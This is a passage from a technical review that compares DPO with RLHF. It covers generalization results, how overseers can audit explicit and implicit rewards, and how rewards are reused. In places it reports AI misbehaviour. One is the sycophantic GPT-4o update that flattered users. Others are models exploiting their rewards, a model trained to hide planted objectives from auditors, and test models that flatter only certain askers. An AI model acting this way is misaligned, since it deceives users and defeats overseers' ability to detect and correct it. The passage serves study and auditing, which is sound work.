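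In November 2026, He and colleagues published a broader comparison, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. They used GPT-5.2 to compare the HH-RLHF models' answers with the starting model's, and also scored the answers with Skywork, a public reward model. They compared the UltraFeedback models with the starting model on AlpacaEval.

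| | HH-RLHF win rate | HH-RLHF Skywork score | AlpacaEval win rate, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 | 68.7% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 7.5 | 69.3% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.8% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 73.3% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 10.4 | 77.9% |

On HH-RLHF, online DPO, PPO and GRPO had almost the same win rate. When He and colleagues varied the penalty, the online versions of DPO and its variants were nearly indistinguishable from RLHF at each distance from the reference model. On AlpacaEval, PPO and GRPO still led online DPO by about 4 points. Across these experiments, RLHF ranges from 4 points ahead of online DPO to 8 points behind it, so reinforcement learning has no consistent advantage once both methods use fresh samples and a reward model.

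Fresh samples did not always help DPO here either. Ordinary DPO had the highest HH-RLHF win rate of the first four methods, but the Skywork model gave it the lowest score. The Skywork model might share some mistakes with the reward model used to train the other three. On a third dataset, HelpSteer3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 65.8% of the time with DPO and 62.6% with GRPO.

Online DPO normally uses an explicit reward model, so its success doesn't show that developers can do without one. Ultra-DPO, the method He and colleagues propose, is better evidence that they can, because it scores fresh answers with the implicit reward. It had the best result in every column of their results table, but it is fragile. Raising the weight on the fresh answers from 0.03 to 0.05 cut the final win rate on HH-RLHF from 87.8% to 54.9%.

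### Small and large departures from the reference model

He and colleagues also traced how win rates changed as the trained models moved away from the reference model. At small, comparable distances, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF with GRPO. They think this is because DPO learns directly from human labels, without the errors a reward model introduces. As DPO moved further away, it kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs, but its win rate peaked and then fell. GRPO's win rate rose with its reward score throughout training.

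They attribute DPO's decline to its fixed comparison data. Once a model writes answers unlike those in the comparisons, learning to tell the compared answers apart may no longer improve what it writes. In a separate test on pairs of the current model's answers, the implicit reward's agreement with GPT-5.2 fell from 60% early in training to 55% at the end. Performance can also decline under RLHF, as the over-optimization experiments described earlier show.

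Which method ranks higher therefore depends on how hard a developer trains, so a study that compares them at only one distance can find either one ahead. The difference was small in the runs that He and colleagues used to compare GPU time, where DPO peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. DPO needed 18.7 hours of GPU time, GRPO 30.6 and PPO 58.1, including the time to train the reward model. The HH-RLHF test used new prompts of a familiar kind, so it doesn't show how well either method performs in a new domain.

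### From Reddit to news again

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the 2023 test with newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries, trained it on human comparisons of such summaries, and then had it summarize news. GPT-5-nano compared the model's summaries with those in the datasets.

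| | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

For someone who wants news summaries, the three methods perform about equally well, with win rates within 2 points of one another. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specializes too much in its training domain, because its win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit posts to news while GRPO's fell by 4. But DPO's drop is large because it did so well on Reddit posts.

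The results for PPO and GRPO are odd. Compared with the fine-tuned model, GRPO gained 3 points on the Reddit posts it trained on and 23 on news, while PPO lost 15 on posts and gained 24 on news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's pattern partly to unstable training that made it lose the Reddit style. It is hard to tell how much either method learned from the comparisons.

The first stage of training mattered more than the choice between these methods. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries before training it on Reddit comparisons, DPO won 68.5% of the time on news, GRPO 60.7% and PPO 58.1%. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 66.9%, 55.9% and 42.9%. DPO therefore benefited most from the news examples, even though all its comparisons came from Reddit.

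Synthetic comparisons helped still more. The researchers had a larger model summarize news articles and labelled its summaries as better than the original ones. DPO on these pairs reached 78.5% on news, and plain fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries reached 83.4%. But the summaries became monotonous. About 10% opened with the stock phrase "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% for models trained on Reddit data, and the judge didn't penalize it.

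The judge's tolerance also matters in another of their tests, where models trained on engineering questions answered cooking questions. Win rates hardly changed, but the models often explained cooking as engineers would. When the researchers told the judge to penalize this, DPO's win rate on cooking questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. A small drop in win rate on unfamiliar data can therefore mean that the judge missed the problem.

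One safety test used OLMo, with cybercrime prompts as the familiar domain and violence prompts as the unfamiliar one. After fine-tuning on synthetic safe answers to the violence prompts, the model answered 95.6% of them safely. Adding DPO on synthetic comparisons reduced this to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO, two other methods that train on fixed data without a reward model, kept it above 95%. The drop seems specific to DPO and perhaps to OLMo, since DPO on Llama stayed above 95%.

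### When the choice of method hardly matters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on Qwen 2.5 models trained with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of new GSM8K problems, compared with 54.4% for fine-tuning on correct solutions and 49.1% for DPO. But on harder competition problems, the best and worst of five methods differed by only 0.54 points. On three tests of general reasoning, the gap was 0.47 points, and no method changed the model's average score by more than 0.29 points.

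These ties don't show that the methods generalize equally well. Training had almost no effect on the general tests, so there was little to compare. Much of the difference on GSM8K came from putting answers in the required format, which may not help on other tests. A program can also check GSM8K answers, so the result is weak evidence about reward models learned from human preferences.

The ranking of the methods also changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, scored 38.7%, the lowest of the main methods that train on fixed data. At 7 billion, it scored 85.8%, the highest in that group. Li did not run reinforcement learning at 7 billion, so we don't know whether its lead over DPO would have lasted. Most comparisons of DPO and RLHF use models of this size or smaller, so applying their results to the largest models is risky.

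In every study in the table except Swamy and colleagues', DPO used fixed answers and at least one competitor used fresh ones.

| Study | Shift | Model size | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DPO study (2023) | Reddit to news | 6 billion | DPO, by 10 points |
| Karouzos and colleagues, fine-tuned on Reddit | Reddit to news | 8 billion | None |
| Karouzos and colleagues, fine-tuned on both | Reddit comparisons, then news | 7 and 8 billion | DPO, by 8 to 11 points over GRPO |
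| He and colleagues, UltraFeedback | New instructions | 7 billion | PPO and GRPO, by 4 to 5 points over DPO |
| He and colleagues, HH-RLHF | New prompts of a familiar kind | 7 billion | DPO, by about 3 points over PPO and GRPO, but last by Skywork score |
| Swamy and colleagues | None | 1.4 and 2.8 billion | Online DPO, by about 6 points over DPO |
| Li | School to competition mathematics | 1.5 billion | None |

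Four comparisons in the table involve a clear change of domain, and RLHF wins none of them. This is not strong evidence for DPO, because three of the four come from two studies of news summaries in which the PPO runs look weak. The evidence that fresh samples help is stronger, but it comes mostly from tests on familiar kinds of prompts.

### Separating the judge, the answers and the update

An experiment could independently vary the judge, the source of the answers and the training loss. Researchers would fit an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model to the same 100,000 chat comparisons, freeze both, and use each as a judge to train new copies of the starting model. The copies would train on either answers written in advance or fresh ones, using either the DPO loss or a policy gradient, the kind of update in PPO and GRPO. When applying a policy gradient to answers written in advance,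 researchers would reweight those answers to allow for changes in the model. They would compare the eight combinations with a baseline of ordinary DPO on the human labels.

The researchers would compare the models on mathematics, code and new chat prompts at several matched distances from the reference model. Programs could check the mathematics and code. People would judge the chat answers, since GPT-5.2 and the Skywork model disagreed in the study by He and colleagues. The experiment would also need repeated runs, because the HH-RLHF win rates of PPO and GRPO in that study varied between runs with standard deviations of 3.0 and 1.9 points. With four runs per combination, the researchers would test each factor by comparing 16 runs with 16 others. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

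If coverage is the main cause of the gap, fresh answers should help with either reward model and either update. If a simple reward model narrows the search, the explicit one should produce better models even on answers written in advance, and its advantage should disappear on tasks with very short answers. If the implicit reward depends too much on particular words, as Razin and colleagues argue, the explicit reward model's advantage should be larger on fresh answers, because their wording differs more from the comparisons. The mathematics and code results would then show whether that advantage holds in other domains or whether the implicit reward model does better there, as it did in some ranking tests.

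## What overseers can learn from a separate reward model

An overseer, such as a developer's safety team or an outside auditor, wants to know what behavior the training process rewards and whether the language model has learned to exploit the reward. This involves four tasks, and an explicit reward model has a different advantage in each.

| Task | With an explicit reward model | With an implicit reward |
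|---|---|---|
| Score chosen test answers | Possible before the language model trains | Possible after DPO, with both sets of weights |
| Find out what is rewarded | Search the scores directly | Search the ratio of two models' probabilities |
| Correct the reward before training | Refit and retest it | Edit the comparisons, rerun DPO and test the result |
| Notice exploitation during training | Compare the scores with another judge | The model's score on its own answers can't reveal it |

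For the first task, explicit and implicit rewards differ mostly in convenience. An overseer who suspects that training rewards flattery can use either to score a flattering reply and a candid one. Implicit rewards depend more on the particular words, so when using one she should repeat the test with several wordings.

Developers can also make corrections with either method, but with DPO they have to train a language model to find out whether a correction worked. That may be practical, because DPO took less than a third as long as PPO in the comparison of GPU time described earlier. A developer could discard a faulty DPO model and train another in less GPU time than one PPO run takes.

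### Why a model's own implicit reward cannot expose it

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, write that DPO comes with "the loss of an explicit, inspectable RM". The main reason to think that this matters concerns the fourth task. Take a DPO-trained model $\pi$ and its implicit reward $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and ask which model would be best for that reward. The formula for the best model gives

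$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\beta} = \pi$$

with no need to normalize. The trained model is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward whatever it has learned, just as the log-probability reward fits any behaviour. The average implicit reward of the answers it writes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

which measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model.

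In the earlier example, annotators valued the plain 300-word answer at 3 and the padded 600-word one at 1.5. Suppose the reference model pads 10% of its answers, the trained model pads 80%, and beta is 1.

| Average score of the model's answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0 | 1.36 |
| Annotators' reward | 2.85 | 1.80 |
| Reward model that counts words | 3.30 | 5.40 |

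The implicit reward rises even though the answers get worse. It would rise by the same amount if the reference model had padded 90% of its answers and training had cut that share to 20%.

A separate reward model is an independent record of what training rewarded, so an overseer can compare it with what the language model learned. In the earlier example with answers J, K and L, the reward model ranked J above L, but the implicit reward of the limited language model trained on it ranked L above J. An overseer with both rankings can see that the language model failed to learn part of the reward. DPO produces only the implicit reward, so an overseer can't make this comparison.

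The table also shows the limit of this argument. The word-counting reward model is independent of the language model, but its score rises too, because the language model is exploiting it. Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimization only because they had a gold model to check the proxy against. An overseer of RLHF likewise needs either people to read the high-scoring answers or a second reward model with different faults.

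A DPO developer can run the same checks by fitting an explicit reward model to the comparisons and using it only as a monitor, or by scoring the current model's answers with an earlier checkpoint's implicit reward. The test is circular only if it scores a model with that model's own current implicit reward.

The preference data are also an independent record. In the J, K and L example with lopsided counts, DPO's implicit reward wrongly ranked J above K. An overseer with a few thousand comparisons of J and K could spot the error by checking the reward's predictions against the labels. For DPO on fixed data, the record contains every judgement used in training. For RLHF, it leaves out the reward model's scores for new answers, which the language model also trains on.

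However, the data alone can't provide a score for an answer that nobody compared. A reward model can, and even a wrong score is worth knowing if a language model is about to train on it. A reward model that a DPO developer fits as a monitor is less informative about such answers, because its predictions may differ from those of the DPO-trained model. They are therefore better evidence about the data than about the DPO-trained model.

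### Searching the whole vocabulary

Scoring hand-picked answers reveals only the faults that someone thought to test for. Christian and colleagues avoided this limitation by giving ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

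Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Gemma ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers in safety data.

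They then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between Wikipedia topics. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the reward models agreed with the website's users at 0.29 on average and with one another at 0.55. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 topics, while the average reward model ranked it around 6,600th. The users were volunteers, not a representative sample, but a gap that large needs an explanation.

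Few overseers would have thought to test for all of this, so the search is good evidence that a separate reward model can reveal unexpected faults. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because one-word answers are unusual and, as Christian and colleagues note, nobody knows how these scores interact with the starting model and the penalty during RLHF.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced part of the pattern to the language models that developers build reward models from. They trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama model scored words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma model scored words about relationships higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. The gap did not come from the comparisons,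 so an overseer who read only those would have missed it.

The follow-up also ran the vocabulary search on an implicit reward, by treating Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained on some reward. The raw log-ratio was nearly useless. Suppose a meaningless fragment goes from a probability of one in a trillion to one in a billion, while a sensible word goes from 20% to 40%. The fragment's log-ratio is 6.9 and the word's is 0.7, so fragments fill the top of the list. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities:

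$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. The word now scores 0.21 and the fragment almost nothing. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and this score recovered them better than the alternatives did. On the original prompt, "Freedom" came out as the word that Llama favours most relative to Gemma, and "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark.

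So the second task is feasible with an implicit reward, but the weighting hides answers that both models rarely give. An overseer may care about those answers because harder training could make them common. The ratio also cancels any preference the trained model shares with its reference model. If both favour "Freedom" equally, that answer's implicit reward is zero, but the trained model will still give it. An audit of a DPO-trained model therefore has to examine its answers as well as its implicit reward.

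### Explaining the scores in words

A list of words doesn't explain why one long answer scores higher than another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose explanations and tested each one. For example, if the proposed explanation is that the higher-scoring answer ends with a summary, another language model removes that summary and adds one to the lower-scoring answer, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the higher-scoring answer's score falls and the other's rises.

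On three open reward models, the trained explainers passed this test 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Most explanations still failed, but failed ones are easy to discard when the reward model is available to score the rewrites. The test would probably work less well on an implicit reward, whose score might change just because the rewrite uses different words.

He, Wu and colleagues also used the explanations to correct the reward. They collected features that the reward models favored but that seemed unrelated to quality, added them to answers that people had rejected, and retrained the models to keep scoring those answers below the preferred ones. The reward models became harder to exploit on benchmarks and largely kept their general accuracy. A DPO developer could add the same pairs to her data, but she would first need something that scores answers to find the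 features.

Other researchers design reward models to be easier to interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text's internal representation as a few active features from a very large set, which GPT-4o then labels. Among the features associated with preferred answers, one responds to structured, analytical content and another to privacy and respect. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides the reward among 20 small experts and describes each by the prompts it handles, such as requests for advice on a personal or academic problem. These labels describe the texts that activate a feature or expert, but without an experiment like the rewriting test, they don't establish that the labelled property caused the score.

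People can also correct an inferred reward directly. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had participants choose between options in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, the program showed what it had inferred, such as a liking for emotional films, and participants could remove or change the inference. In two pre-registered experiments with about 450 people each, the edits made predictions of later choices more accurate, and participants preferred the resulting profiles.

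This comes closest to the third task, correction before training, but the models were small, each describing one person's taste along ten dimensions. Those ten dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for films and moral dilemmas, while fifteen dimensions captured only 6% for chatbot answers. A chatbot's reward model may depend on many things that no such short list includes.

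### Reading the comparisons instead

Overseers lose little under DPO if they can learn the same things from the preference data as from a separate reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on seven widely used datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers in each pair, had a language model describe each feature, and measured how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

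In data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and users chose the answer that complied. In the HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and would then train on contradictory signals without knowing it.

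Movva and colleagues also repaired the data by swapping the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of *RewardBench 2*, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. A DPO developer could make the same repair, since it doesn't require a reward model. But the researchers used a reward model to check that the repair had worked, which was much easier than training and testing a chatbot.

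The readable features predicted people's choices with about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, leaving the rest unexplained. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which has a language model summarize a dataset as a list of written principles, found fewer significant preferences and missed the preference against refusals.

A more basic limit is that data analysis describes what annotators chose, and a network may learn something else from those choices. In another dataset, Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points because the topic was irrelevant to most of the prompts, not because the annotators were hostile to the environment. A model trained on this data could learn to avoid irrelevant remarks, or to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it. A developer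 has to test a trained model to find out which. An explicit reward model allows that test before the chatbot exists.

### Looking for planted biases

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, for example that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to hide this. Auditing teams looked for its hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

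Although it concerns reward model biases, this study is weak evidence for keeping a reward model. The language model believed that reward models had these biases, but no actual reward model needed to have them. A team could discover, without scoring any answers, that the language model adds chocolate to recipes because of a supposed bias. The study shows that auditors can sometimes uncover a hidden objective in a trained language model, but that doing so is hard.

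Kocher and colleagues later examined an open copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, in a way that amounts to reading an implicit reward. They fed ordinary web text to the trained model and its starting model and subtracted one model's logits from the other's. At any point in the text,

$$\ell_{\text{trained}}(v) - \ell_{\text{start}}(v) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(v)} + c$$

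where $v$ is a possible next token and $c$ is the same for every token. Ranking tokens by this difference is therefore the same as ranking them by implicit reward. The researchers counted which tokens most often appeared among the largest increases, typically over 1,000 texts with 30 positions in each.

One pass over this text found tokens matching at least a third of the 52 biases, with "AI", "Kotlin" and "chocolate" near the top of the list. Further searches on Spanish and multilingual texts found colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. None of these searches needed a reward model or the training data.

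However, an auditor learns only a topic from a token. "Kotlin" is a programming language, but the planted bias was that reward models penalize one feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without the list would have to guess the rule and test it on the model.

*Diff Mining* works on any two models with the same vocabulary, whether the second was trained with DPO, RLHF or another method. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) instead changes the training so that people can inspect the result. It uses SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, to train an adapter on UltraFeedback. The adapter acts on sparse features that people can examine. This would help a developer who plans for it before training, but not someone who receives an ordinary DPO-trained model.

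Testing behaviour requires even less access, but the tester has to try the right situation. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with 14 hidden behaviours for testers to practise on. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so a tester who never claims to work there would miss the behaviour. A reward model doesn't remove this difficulty, because if the reward for flattery depends on who is asking, an overseer has to include the asker's identity in the prompts she scores.

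### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

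So the fault reached the public even though separate reward signals existed. The account describes tests of the finished model, including automatic evaluations, trials by expert testers and a comparison with a small number of users. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

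Separate signals would have allowed a simple check before training. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 1 point. At 50%, the flattering reply leads by half a point. Someone still has to think to compare candid and flattering replies, and OpenAI's account suggests that the problem was that nobody did.

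The user trial was also weak because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that has learned to earn such ratings will do well on them whether or not it is sycophantic. A DPO-trained model's implicit reward has a similar problem. An overseer can use a reward signal as an independent check only if she compares it with something that training did not use.

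The separate signals may have helped OpenAI identify the thumbs signal as a likely cause within a week. But a DPO developer who had added comparisons built from users' ratings would have had reason to suspect those ratings too.

### Who gets to look

An explicit reward model helps outside auditors only if the developer publishes it or lets them query it. The ten models that Christian and colleagues searched were openly available, and none is known to have been used to train a leading commercial chatbot. An early essay in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, had called for a laboratory to release a general preference model so that academics could evaluate it.

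The preference data are hard to obtain too. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert says that very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Contracts with the companies that supply annotators often forbid publication. OpenAI released its full instructions to the InstructGPT labellers but later deleted them. Lambert concludes that outsiders can't check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received, and he calls the link between data and behaviour largely unaudited.

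Outsiders can sometimes examine an implicit reward more easily than a separate reward model. If a developer publishes the weights of both the trained model and its reference model, anyone can compute the ratio, even if the developer used RLHF and kept the reward model private. However, *RewardBench* found that some developers of DPO models don't disclose which reference model they used.

### Measuring the benefit for auditors

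None of these audits compares teams that had a reward model with teams that did not. For a direct comparison, researchers could plant 20 faults in one set of comparisons and use it to train the same starting model with DPO and with RLHF. Half the faults would be in the labels, such as a preference for flattery when the user claims to be an expert. The other half would come from gaps in the data, such as annotators never seeing a padded answer, and the researchers would use fresh human judgements to confirm that the trained models had picked up these faults. If DPO and RLHF produced different faults, the researchers would score each team only on the faults in its own model.

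| Training | What the auditors can use |
|---|---|
| DPO | The trained model |
| DPO | The trained and reference models |
| DPO | Both models and the comparisons |
| DPO | All of these, and a reward model fitted only for inspection |
| RLHF | Both models, the comparisons and the reward model used in training |

The researchers would assign teams at random and give each the same number of hours. They would count the faults each team found and its false alarms, then let the team correct the data or the reward, retrain the model and check whether the faults had gone. With ten teams in each row and about half the faults found, the difference between two rows in the share found would have a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points, or more if teams differ much in skill. Automated auditors, like the GPT-5 agent that Kocher and colleagues used in some of their tests, would make more repetitions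 practical.

Comparing the third and fourth rows would measure how much a reward model helps someone who already has the data. It should help most with faults caused by gaps in the data. Comparing the last two rows matters more for choosing a training method. If teams in both rows find and fix about as many faults, a developer can train with DPO and fit a separate reward model for her auditors. If the RLHF teams do clearly better, auditors need the reward that the language model was trained on.

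## Whether a reward can be reused for new models and tasks

If a reward captures what people want, developers should be able to keep using it after they replace the language model first trained on it. According to the case for a separate reward model, the reward should still work after changes ranging from a new reference model to new tools. Whether it does depends on how developers reuse it, because some uses expose its mistakes much more than others.

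| Reuse | What the reward has to do |
|---|---|
| Choose among sampled answers | Rank a few answers from one model, with no training on the scores |
| Filter data | Rank existing answers, so that a model can imitate the best |
| Label new comparisons | Rank pairs of a model's answers for another round of DPO |
| Train a new base model | Score answers throughout training, as the model learns what scores well |
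| Move to a new language or domain | Any of the above, on unfamiliar text |

Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO in 2024 but still used a separate reward model to filter training data. It sampled 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on the results before running DPO. Meta went through this cycle six times and collected new comparisons for each, so it didn't rely on one fixed set of preferences.

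### From one language to another

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for reuse. The researchers fitted one reward model for each of six languages, using summaries that people had rated as good or bad. All the reward models started from the same multilingual language model. For each target language, a model fine-tuned on summaries in that language generated 64 candidates, and a reward model picked one. PaLM 2, a much larger language model, then compared the pick with an ordinary summary by the same fine-tuned model. A win rate of 50% means the reward didn't help.

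| Language of the summaries | Reward from the same language | Reward from English | Worst reward from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| English | 55.5% | – | 46.5% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 59.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 56.3% |

The win rate averaged 58.8% over all 30 pairs of different languages, practically the same as the 58.7% for rewards from the same language. Only four pairs fell below 50%. The English reward did better than the same-language reward in all five other languages, although this may be partly because it was trained on about 14,000 ratings and the others on about 8,000 each. Reusing a reward also did slightly better than translating the ratings and fitting a new reward model in the target language, which averaged 57.5%.

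Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in a different language can be better because it is harder to exploit. If a Spanish reward model gives higher scores to text with certain Spanish words, a model writing in Spanish can overuse them, but a model writing in German can't. Their direct evidence is weak. A simple formula based on word counts explained 65% of the variation in rewards when the languages matched and 63% when they didn't.

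Human judges broadly agreed with PaLM 2. They preferred Spanish summaries picked by the English reward 67.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the Spanish reward. Results were more uneven for chatbot answers, where the Spanish reward did well on English answers (71.4%) but the English reward barely helped on Spanish ones (52.0%). Each figure comes from only 100 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 5 points or more.

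The transfer also worked in most cases when the researchers trained the summarizers with PPO, a harder test than picking from samples. But the trained models stayed fairly close to their starting points, so they had limited opportunity to exploit the rewards. All six languages also have plenty of text online.

This experiment did not test an implicit reward. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards ranked translated answers less accurately than explicit rewards did in most of their runs, so an implicit reward would probably transfer less well between languages.

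### A reward that chooses well but trains badly

Wu and colleagues changed the language but kept the same base model, while Malik and colleagues did the reverse. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO, and measured its average score on nine tests. They also had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers that the language model gave before PPO training. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately made bad.

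| Reward models | Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* | Test score, best of 16 | Test score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with comparisons on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with comparisons on other prompts only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

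The PPO scores start from 54.1, and DPO on the same comparisons reached 60.3. (The tests for best-of-16 were slightly different, so the last two columns aren't comparable with each other.)

The three Llama-based reward models were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at choosing among samples, yet nearly useless for training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with success at choosing among samples. For PPO, accuracy mattered very little once a reward model was decent and matched the model it was training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that among the top reward models on the original *RewardBench*, higher scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

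The mismatch here is surprisingly small, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not test reward models from a different family, such as Qwen, because a different tokenizer would have complicated the PPO code. I would guess that those models do no better.

It is still unclear why a reward model can work for choosing between answers but fail for training. When it only picks from 16 samples, every candidate is an answer the starting model could already produce. PPO moves the model towards answers that are new to both it and the reward model. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, which could push a Tulu model towards writing like Llama. However, the failure involves only three reward models, all built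 on the same starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues got very large gains when they trained Llama with someone else's public reward model, which shows that reusing a reward model can work.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and refit it on their own language model, instead of downloading the finished network. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the benefit claimed in the structural argument. If every new base model needs a refitted reward model, developers are reusing the comparisons, which a DPO developer has too. The refitted reward model's remaining advantage is that it can score the new model's own answers. This advantage doesn't last indefinitely, since Wu and colleagues note that developers should ideally collect new reward data from time to time to avoid over-optimization.

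### An implicit reward that labels its own model's answers

Implicit rewards have proved more reusable than DPO's critics suggest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used one to continue training the model that contained it. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a DPO-trained model and scored each answer by its implicit reward minus a penalty for length. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They mixed these pairs with some of the original comparisons, ran DPO again, and repeated the process with the new model.

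Two rounds of the new method raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two more rounds of DPO on the original comparisons raised it to only 21.0%. Zephyr's win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7% with the new method but fell to 5.0% with continued training on the old data.

It may seem odd that this works at all, since a DPO-trained model is already optimal for its own implicit reward. But it is optimal only for the original penalty, which measures distance from the original reference model. Each new round measures distance from the latest model instead. Suppose the new labels follow the implicit reward exactly, with Bradley-Terry noise, and DPO fits them perfectly with the same beta. Starting from the trained model $\pi_0$, the next model is

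$$\pi_1 \;\propto\; \pi_0\cdot\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}$$

This is the best model for the same reward at half the original beta. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities would go from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Another round would reduce beta to a third of its original value. In the ideal case, relabelling adds no information about what people want and only weakens the penalty. In practice, applying the reward to answers that the first comparisons didn't cover may bring a further gain.

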